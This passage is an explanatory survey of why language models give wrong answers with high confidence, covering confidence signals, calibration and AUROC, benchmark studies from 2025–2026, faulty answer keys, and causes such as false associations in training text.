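# Shared blind spots between a language model's errors and its own confidence

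## What is a shared blind spot between errors and confidence?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. People use these probabilities, and several other numbers, to measure how confident a model is in an answer. Some wrong answers score very high on all of these measures. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) report an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model made by Meta. When asked what gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, the model answered hydrogen gas, with a probability of 0.98. The right answer is hydrogen chloride.

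The model made this error even though it could answer the question correctly. Simhi and colleagues first ran each question several times on its own and kept only those the model consistently got right. For this question, the model had correctly answered hydrogen chloride. When they added a short preamble in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project, the model gave a wrong answer with apparent certainty.

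Many wrong answers change when the question is repeated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and got three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who repeats that question can see that the model is unreliable here, but repeating the hydrochloric acid question gives no such hint.

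A high-confidence error is a wrong answer given with confidence above a stated threshold. A shared blind spot is a set of questions on which the same cause makes the model err and keeps its confidence high. "Shared" refers to this common cause, and whether several models have the same blind spots is a separate question. A single high-confidence error may belong to a blind spot, but it isn't enough to establish one. Much of the work is in distinguishing real blind spots from the errors that any imperfect model makes.

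### Confidence signals

A confidence signal is any number that people take as a model's confidence in an answer. The signal that takes the least computation is token probability, which was 0.98 in the example. Simhi and colleagues use only the probability of the answer's first token, because they noticed that later tokens tend to have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right. For example, once a model has written "Miley", "Cyrus" follows almost automatically. A variant uses the difference in probability between the two most probable first tokens.

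One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but that number depends on more than the content of the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models and found that the models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that appeared to come from a user.

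P(True) combines the two approaches. The model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true", so it is again a token probability, but for a verdict on the answer.

Agreement among samples can be measured without probabilities, by asking the model the same question many times with some randomness and counting how often its answers match. Simhi and colleagues use the score 1 − |U|/|S|, where |S| is the number of samples and |U| is the number of different answers. With ten samples, the score ranges from 0 when all the answers differ to 0.9 when they are all identical.

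Plain counting treats "hydrogen chloride" and "HCl gas" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy repairs this by first grouping the samples into clusters with the same meaning and then measuring how widely the probability spreads over the clusters. Simhi and colleagues compute it approximately, as

SE ≈ −(1/C) Σ log p(cᵢ | x),

where x is the prompt, C is the number of clusters and p(cᵢ | x) is the probability of the i-th cluster. If all samples mean the same thing there is one cluster with probability 1, and the entropy is log 1 = 0. Three equally likely birthdays would give log 3, about 1.1. The hydrogen gas answer had a semantic entropy of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to the computer's rounding error.

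Finally, a probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, here to predict whether an answer is right. Unlike the other signals, it needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) as evidence that a model's internal states and its replies to direct questions both carry information about accuracy.

All of these are forms of self-assessment because, once a probe is trained, they use only the outputs and internal states of the model that gave the answer. A single cause could therefore, in principle, corrupt several of them at once.

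### Calibration and AUROC

There are two common ways to grade a confidence signal, and they measure different things. Calibration compares the stated numbers with the share of answers that turn out right. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, give the usual definition, which they take from a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. A model with prediction Ŷ, true answer Y and confidence P̂ has perfect calibration if

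P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

Of all the answers at 80% confidence, then, 80% are right.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If a model is right on 80% of questions and gives every answer 80% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same number. If it instead gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but a user who trusts the answers marked 98% will be wrong every time.

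The fault in the second case is much easier to repair. One can collect some graded answers, fit a curve from score to accuracy, and use it to correct the scores. Rescaling doesn't change AUROC as long as the scores stay in the same order, but no rescaling will separate the first model's errors from its right answers.

Both measures are averages, so they can miss blind spots. Simhi and colleagues argue that researchers who judge a signal by its AUROC overlook wrong answers that come with high certainty. A signal can rank most pairs of answers correctly and still give a group of errors its highest confidence scores.

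### Known and unknown unknowns

The distinction between errors with a warning and errors without one comes from earlier work on classifiers. In 2011, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost borrowed Donald Rumsfeld's terms for it in *Beat the Machine*. A known unknown is a case that a model gets wrong with low confidence. An unknown unknown is a case that it gets wrong with high confidence, so its confidence gives no warning of the error.

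One example is a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that ads do not appear beside it. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed. The usual shortcut is to review the pages on which the classifier is least certain. This finds errors faster, but nearly all of them are known unknowns, because the method skips every decision the classifier made with confidence.

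Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find pages that a classifier mislabeled, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that grew with the classifier's confidence in its mistake. In the hate-speech task, the classifier had mislabeled 27% of the pages that participants submitted, compared with 9% in a conventional review that sampled evenly across confidence levels. The classifier had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors that participants found.

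They then tested whether these errors follow patterns. A new model trained only on the errors from the game learned to sort them well, which suggests that they do. It did poorly on the errors from the conventional review, and a model trained on those did poorly on the errors from the game. So the confident mistakes seem to form coherent areas of their own. Some of that coherence may come from the players, though, since a person who finds one page that earns a bonus will look for more like it.

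*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives a clear example of the mechanism. A classifier has to tell dogs from cats, but its training pictures happen to show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier can rely on colour alone and ignore noses and whiskers. When it is then shown a white dog, it labels the dog a cat with high confidence.

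The colour rule gives the white dog the wrong label, and it also gives that label a high score because the picture is an easy one by that rule. The shape of the dog's nose would have been evidence against the label, but the model doesn't use it. The model will make the same mistake on every other white dog, so its errors cluster instead of occurring at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues built a search method on this clustering. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, call such a region of systematic, confident mistakes a "blind spot".

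### The skill to answer and the skill to judge

Kruger and Dunning (1999) made a similar argument about people in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. They argued that in many fields, people need the same skill to answer well as to tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, someone who cannot write a grammatical sentence cannot recognise one either, and so does not notice the mistake. In four studies of Cornell undergraduates, on humour, logic and grammar, students in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile but placed themselves around the 62nd.

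The paper is best known for those percentiles, but two of its other results are more relevant to the argument. In the grammar study, Kruger and Dunning had the best and worst students return some weeks later to grade five other people's tests. The top group's grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the bottom group's at 0.37. The weak students were also worse at judging other people's answers, which is hard to explain by vanity.

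The other result comes from the last study, in which 140 students attempted ten logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The bottom group of 37 solved 0.3 puzzles on average but believed they had solved 5.5. Half the students then received ten minutes of training in this kind of problem, and everyone marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom group, students with training marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those without it. These trained students also lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0. Plausibly, many of them had applied one wrong rule to every puzzle. Their answers would then be nearly all wrong, with no inconsistency to notice, much as with the white dogs.

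Kruger and Dunning limit the claim to skills that depend mainly on knowledge. Dunking a basketball is not one of them, and coaches who know the game thoroughly are well aware that they cannot dunk. The claim also requires that a person have some idea of how to produce an answer. Few people overrate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs, because most would not know how to begin.

The main objection is statistical. Test scores depend on both skill and luck, so the bottom quarter on any one test includes a disproportionate number of people who were unlucky. Because of this regression to the mean, low scorers will tend to overestimate their scores even if they know themselves as well as anyone does, and high scorers will tend to underestimate theirs. If people also generally rate themselves above average, the result is a large overestimate at the bottom and a small underestimate at the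 top, which is the pattern Kruger and Dunning found. *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) reports that the asymmetry disappeared when the analysis removed either effect, and Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, also explain the pattern without assuming any lack of self-insight.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection and replied that regression alone would make the top group's estimates as far off as the bottom group's. That is true, but it does not answer the combined account. Their training study is a better reply, because regression cannot explain why people revise their view of a test they have already taken. However, the training taught a method for solving the problems on the test. The study therefore shows that people who have learned the solution can mark their old answers, but it is weaker evidence about why their first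 estimates were so high.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, ran the most careful test of the dual-burden account among these studies, and they preregistered it. Their 151 participants solved 48 visual puzzles, which measured skill, and then 90 more, rating their confidence from 1 to 4 after each. Measuring skill and estimation error on separate puzzles minimizes regression to the mean. Less skilled participants still overestimated their rank more, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and overestimation. But in a statistical model that split this correlation into its possible sources, the scores themselves accounted for it, and self-insight had a weak effect in the opposite direction. Weak performers were also less confident than strong ones.

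One part of the original argument still holds. The worse people were at the puzzles, the less their confidence ratings separated their right answers from their wrong ones (the two abilities had a correlation of 0.66). McIntosh and colleagues found no extra flaw in how weak performers judged themselves. These people had less information to judge by, which limited both their answers and their ratings. This lack of information can cause a limited kind of shared failure, but high confidence requires something like the colour rule, a wrong method that looks as if it works. The puzzles were all of similar difficulty and probably contained few such traps, so the study cannot establish how people behave on questions that do. The wider dispute also continues. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* argues that other researchers have repeatedly refuted the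 statistical accounts as complete explanations.

In language models too, overconfidence is not by itself evidence of a blind spot. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compares six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's estimates were more accurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Both patterns would appear if confidence merely varied less than accuracy does, so showing a blind spot requires looking at which questions the models get wrong.

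### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Its confidence signal is above a chosen threshold for 700 of the answers, and 60 of those are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Below the threshold | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

A person who checks only the 300 doubtful answers finds 140 errors and misses the other 60, or 30% of the total. If the signal is used only to sort answers above and below the threshold, its AUROC is 0.75, which many people would call respectable.

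Not all 60 errors are signs of a blind spot. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, point out that a calibrated model should still make some errors above a confidence threshold, because a confidence of 97% means being wrong 3% of the time. If the mean confidence of the 700 answers is 97%, calibration predicts 700 × 0.03 = 21 errors, so the other 39 are excess.

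Bennette and colleagues express the same comparison as a ratio, the Standardized Discovery Ratio, which divides the errors found by the errors expected:

SDR = (number of wrong answers) / Σ(1 − p̂),

where p̂ is the confidence of each answer in the set. Here it is 60/21, or about 2.9. A ratio of 1 means that errors turn up at the rate the confidence implies. Luck is not a serious explanation for 2.9 in this case: if the errors were independent, the count would vary around 21 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The inference does need a random sample, or the full set as here. A search that deliberately hunts for errors can push the ratio above 1 without proving that the model is overconfident in general.

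The 39 excess errors show overconfidence, which may only mean that the model's confidence is slightly too high on every answer. The 700 answers are right 91.4% of the time, so relabelling 97% as 91.4% would remove the excess. But suppose that 600 of the answers contain 18 errors, exactly the expected 3%, and that the other 100, all on one kind of question, contain 42. Relabelling would then make the model underconfident on the 600 and leave it badly overconfident on the 100, where it is right only 58% of the time. This is how a shared blind spot appears in the figures. The totals are the same in both cases, so one has to look at where the errors fall, and then find the cause.

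Bennette and colleagues calibrated their image classifiers on separate data before looking for excess errors, to remove any general inflation of the confidence scores. But even with perfect calibration over the 700 answers as a whole, the model would have a blind spot if all 21 expected errors fell on the same narrow subject.

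## How often are language models confidently wrong?

There is no single rate, because the rate depends on the questions, the confidence signal, the threshold and the denominator. In the worked example, the 60 high-confidence errors are 30% of the model's errors, 8.6% of the answers above the threshold and 6% of all answers. Figures from 2026 range from about 5% to over 60%, and much of that spread comes from these differences in measurement.

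### Agreement on hard science questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected for a graduate computer science course. They used OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each person asked a model each of their assigned questions 50 times. Ding treats the most common of the 50 answers as the model's answer, and uses the share of the 50 that match it as the confidence signal.

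Agreement weakly predicted correctness. Ding computed the rank correlation between the two for twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. All twelve correlations were positive, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation. The lowest was for gpt-4.1, the largest of the three models, on GPQA. The table gives the GPQA results at a threshold of 80% agreement. Its last column can be calculated from the other three.

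| Model | Right overall | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Share of all errors that have at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 47% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 39% |
| gpt-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 71% |

When gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases (95% interval: 40% to 56%). The model was no more accurate than mini, but it gave the same answer more often. A person who checked only the answers below 80% agreement would have missed about 71% of its errors.

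Many of these errors recurred when someone else ran the same question with a different prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who tried the question, and on 50% it was confidently wrong for at least one. These figures use a stricter definition from Ding, which also requires that at most 30% of the samples be right. "Every person" is less demanding than it sounds, because an average of only 2.5 people ran each combination of question, model and prompt.

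The course participants had not logged which version of each model they used, so a change by OpenAI could have affected the comparison. In May 2026, Ding repeated part of it with dated versions from April 2025, using 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each. Both models got 48% right. Average agreement was 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for mini, and gpt-4.1 reached the 80% threshold on 81% of questions, compared with 63% for mini. The rerun reproduced the main pattern but was too small to confirm that agreement is also worse at ranking gpt-4.1's answers.

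A model that consistently picks the same letter may not consistently pick the same answer. In a further test on 48 questions, Ding shuffled the four options twice to see whether the models still chose the same content. gpt-4.1 did so in all three orders on 56% of questions, and mini on 35%. Both models also picked option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Ding concludes that part of the apparent confidence is a preference for certain positions.

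That preference cannot explain why Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after the shuffle. The original set had 12 right answers under each letter, and random shuffling keeps them roughly even, so avoiding D should lower accuracy by about the same amount before and after. Memorised answer letters could have caused the fall, but it could also be due to chance, because the intervals overlap.

Ding also tried three Claude models from Anthropic on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples each. The largest, Opus 4.7, had at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers and was slightly more accurate overall (63% against 58%). The pattern resembles that of OpenAI's models, but Ding calls this check exploratory. Ding could not control the sampling temperature, and the Claude models reason internally before they answer.

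gpt-4.1 and the Claude models come from different companies but often chose the same wrong option. When gpt-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with the 38% expected from their general preferences among the options. gpt-4.1 matched Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model, on 10 of 15 and Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, though chance could explain the Opus result. Agreement between models is therefore weak protection against error on such questions. Larger studies test this directly.

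Another confidence signal would probably not have changed the result. On 50 GPQA questions with mini, agreement among sampled answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), though the intervals were wide. Agreement did help decide when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers converged used 60% fewer samples without making more errors.

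The 48% figure may not hold for other models or tasks. It comes from an April 2025 model, not trained to reason at length, answering questions written to be hard for experts. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Ding also notes that some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would inflate the figure.

### Errors on facts the model has

When a model gets a hard question wrong, it is unclear whether the model lacked the knowledge. In July 2026, Hu, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a person in terms that fit both scientists, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. For example, the description fits Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, but the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must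 choose between the two names. In separate conversations, it also answers two short questions about whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did.

The table shows the share of wrong choices and the model's average stated confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, grouped by how many of the short questions the model got right.

| Model and setting | Wrong, both facts known | Wrong, one fact known | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
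|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 7.9% | 34.0% | 91 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 6.2% | 36.7% | 91 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 19.0% | 39.9% | 72 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 2.6% | 27.7% | 88 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.0% | 19.0% | 97 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2.6% | 27.3% | 99 | 93 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.5% | 41.3% | 85 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 6.0% | 27.0% | 93 | 86 |

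Knowing both facts made errors much rarer in most settings but did not remove them. Because models knew both facts for most questions, these cases still made up a large share of the errors, at 53% for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning and 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors, so the models could compare the facts when given them. Gemini's low error rate should be read with some caution because Hu and colleagues used a Gemini model to write the questions.

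Average stated confidence was usually lower on wrong answers than on right ones, but for DeepSeek without reasoning it was the same on both. These averages do not show how many errors lie above any given confidence threshold, but Gemini's average of 93 on wrong answers means that it stated high confidence in most of them.

On a few questions, the models got both short answers backwards. A model that reasoned consistently from those answers would always choose the wrong scientist, but the models did so only 36% to 56% of the time. Although each setting had at most 51 such questions, the result suggests that models often choose between the names without using the facts they give when asked directly.

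Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are common in training text and override the deciding fact. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues had no access to the training data, and their mathematical argument assumes that the prompt does not shift the odds between the two candidate associations, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A simple preference for famous names does not fit the results, because GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was wrong on 8.2% of questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and on 13.5% otherwise.

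### Are less accurate models more overconfident?

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, argue that they are. In a paper of February 2026, they asked four models 6,000 questions each from four benchmarks and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. Their measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

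ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and mean confidence in the bin. Zero is perfect.

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered 23.3% of questions correctly with a mean confidence of 95.7, for an ECE of 0.73. The other three models answered 71% to 81% correctly, with ECEs from 0.12 to 0.27. Kimi's result is hard to believe, so it isn't clear evidence that the weakest model is the most overconfident. On HellaSwag, a benchmark with four options per question, Kimi scored 6.6%, while guessing would give 25%. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the answers were read or scored.

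The confidence data are also flawed, because some of the recorded scores must lie outside the 0 to 100 scale. Scores within that scale with a mean of 86.0, as for Claude Haiku 4.5, cannot have a standard deviation above √(86 × 14), or about 35, but the paper reports 41.0. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest possible value is about 7, and the paper reports 16.1.

Without Kimi, the pattern disappears. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, at 80.9%, but its mean confidence was 99.5, a gap of 19 points. Haiku 4.5 was right on 75.4% and had a gap of 11. Three models are too few to settle the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence also had almost no correlation with whether it was right (0.01), which is more informative than the comparison between models if the figures are roughly right. It gave nearly every answer, right or wrong, a confidence score close to 100.

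### Figures for current models

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, is a common source of calibration figures. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports each model's root-mean-square calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy and gives large gaps more weight. On the August 2025 leaderboard, the errors ranged from 34% to 89%. The top model had an error of 50% and answered 25.3% of questions correctly, which matches the accuracy that the University of Sydney (2026) gives for GPT-5. These figures are now out of date, and they never represented ordinary use. A question with an exact answer entered the exam only if several leading models had failed it, so models make far more errors on the exam than they would on a random sample of questions.

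The most recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions that the testing company Artificial Analysis updated in October 2026. Models may decline to answer, so the decision to answer serves as the confidence signal. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22%.

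Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered only 11% wrongly and mostly declined to answer the rest. These two figures imply that it was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but over four times as many wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero. They have improved by more than the scores show, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

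*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models in early August 2026 on 3,000 questions that they had little or no chance of answering. The questions concerned invented people or places, events after a model's training, very obscure facts, or values blacked out in documents. The models had to answer without reasoning at length first. A wrong answer stated without qualification counts as a confident error here, whatever confidence score the model later gives it. The rate of confident errors was 11% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 16% for Claude 5 Sonnet, 32% for DeepSeek V4, 63% for GPT-5.4-mini and 65% for GPT-4o mini. Human coders who checked 560 responses found smaller differences between models than the automatic scoring did.

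Şenol and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence and computed the ECE on unqualified answers. The two measures rank some models differently. GPT-5.4-mini gave the second-highest share of unqualified wrong answers, but its ECE of 0.37 was the second-lowest. Claude 4.5 Haiku rarely gave unqualified wrong answers, but its ECE was 0.42. A model can answer without hedging and then report low confidence when asked, so a ranking by one signal may not hold for another.

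### Wrong answer keys

All of these counts rely on an answer key, and mistakes in the key affect some confidence levels more than others. If a model answers a question correctly with high confidence but the key is wrong, the scoring records a high-confidence error. A better model gives more correct, confident answers, so more of the key's mistakes produce these false high-confidence errors.

Most of a model's repeated failures on a benchmark can come from faulty questions, answer keys or grading rather than from a blind spot. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues took the text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and selected the 98 on which the original scoring rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Physicists then reviewed each question. They blamed the question or its answer key in 86 cases, the grading in 4 and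 the model in only 8.

Some of the 86 left out an assumption that the answer depends on, rather than having a wrong number in the key. Similarly, a question about a magnetic model in another benchmark, CritPt, does not specify which of two common conventions it uses, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Grading faults can be even simpler. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

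The way Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions makes matters worse, because it selected questions that several leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong answer key can pass that test because the models answer it correctly. Human reviewers were supposed to catch such cases, but in a 2025 audit cited by Ansari and colleagues, FutureHouse judged about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

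Experts also make this kind of mistake when they write new questions. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and tested five AI systems on them. They first judged that GPT-6 Astra had made errors on several problems besides the one it finally failed. Closer inspection showed that the errors were in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time. Astra finally solved 49 of the 50 problems. The one it failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the solution depends partly on a play on the wording.

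In the worked example, suppose that 20 of the 60 high-confidence errors have bad labels and that the model had answered those questions correctly.

| | As first marked | With 20 labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence errors | 60 | 40 |
| Accuracy above the threshold | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| Errors found ÷ the 21 expected | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Share of all errors above the threshold | 30% | 22% |
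| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The model is still overconfident, since it made 40 errors when 21 were expected, a much larger gap than chance would produce. But the excess has fallen by about half, from 39 to 19. Even a good benchmark can have enough wrong answer keys to account for that drop. The model is right and above the confidence threshold on 660 questions, so if 3% of all keys are wrong, about 20 of those correct answers will be counted as confident errors.

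Bad labels can also produce the clustering that marks a blind spot. Take the version of the example where 42 of the errors fall among 100 questions of one kind. If all 20 bad labels were in that group, its true accuracy would be 78% rather than 58%, still well below 97%. If the labels were wrong for all 42, there would be no blind spot. Bad labels can easily end up in one group when one person writes all the questions on a subject, or when a grader rejects one way of writing a formula. Experts can catch these labels by checking the high-confidence errors before anyone looks for a cause, but checking only those errors would miss wrong answers that were marked correct because they matched a wrong key.

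Wrong answer keys probably account for only part of the errors that Ding counted. Of the 46 questions that gpt-4.1 and the three Claude models all answered, six were marked wrong for all four models. On one of those six, every model answered D and the key is B. If all six keys were wrong, and the same proportion held for the full set, gpt-4.1's 48% would fall to roughly 31%. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the keys come from Wikipedia-linked profiles. If a profile omits an award, a question may wrongly assume that the scientist never received it. Showing the model the profile cannot reveal the mistake, because the award is missing there too. Ten questions were answered incorrectly in all eight settings, and those are the ones to check first.

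Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol still failed at least three of four attempts on 45 of the 462 questions in the repaired versions of their six benchmarks. One question required the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead.

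## Why does a model stay confident when it is wrong?

In the white dog example, the colour rule produced both the wrong label and the high score. Such a simple rule is rarely easy to identify in language models, but researchers have proposed three main causes for their confident errors. The first is a false association, where training text links two things so strongly that the model gives the associated answer even when the question asks for something else. The second is a reward for guessing, which teaches a model to give a definite answer when it has little information to support one. The third is failed recall, where the model can produce the right answer but gives a wrong one under a particular prompt.

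More than one of these can affect the same answer, but they predict different patterns.

| Cause | Where confident errors should be common | Can the model give the right answer when asked another way? | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| False association | Well-known subjects, which have many strong associations | Not necessarily | Evidence from outside the model |
| Reward for guessing | Facts that training text rarely mentions | No | Penalties for wrong answers |
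| Failed recall | Questions whose answer depends on how the prompt is worded | Yes | Rewording, or time to reason |

### False associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" has used that real link, but the answer is false because he was born in Honolulu. A model that gives "Portland" as the birthplace of an obscure Brenda Johnston has used no link to her and has only picked a city that fits the sentence. As a contrasting example of a right answer, the paper says that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

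The experiment used facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata, a public database. Cheang and colleagues turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is", and had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete 12,293 of them.

They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the person's name. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If one blocks attention from the tokens of the name, the model has to finish the sentence with almost no information about whom it concerns. An answer that came from the name should then become much less probable, while an answer that came from the form of the sentence should hardly change. The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

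JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where P and Q are the model's probabilities for the next token before and after blocking, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. JS is zero if blocking changes nothing.

A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one if it is below that average.

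| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend on the threshold, which is an average over correct answers. Some correct answers must therefore fall below it too, and a lower threshold would have counted more errors as associated.

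Associated errors are more common on questions about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, LLaMA was right on 5% of questions, made associated errors on 1% and made unassociated errors on 94%. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors were therefore about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated errors will be more common in practice than in the full set.

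Inside the model, associated errors look like correct answers. When information about a person reaches the last token before the answer, it moves the model's internal state there in a direction specific to that person. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the states behind correct answers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to one another (1 means the same direction), and so did the states behind associated errors. The states behind unassociated errors were more alike, at about 0.5, because the sentences' shared wording still dominated them. They formed a separate cluster, while associated errors were scattered among the correct answers.

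This matters for any detector that reads those states. The table gives the AUROC of several signals for LLaMA, each tested on 200 correct answers and 200 errors of one kind.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
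| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

An AUROC of 0.49 for token probability means LLaMA was as confident in its associated errors as in its correct answers. Mistral's results were similar.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to refuse instead of giving a wrong answer. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 errors of one kind, either associated or unassociated, each paired with a refusal, along with 1,000 correct answers it was meant to keep giving. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 28% of the questions behind associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It had learned to refuse when it had no information about the person, which doesn't help it tell a false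 association from a true one.

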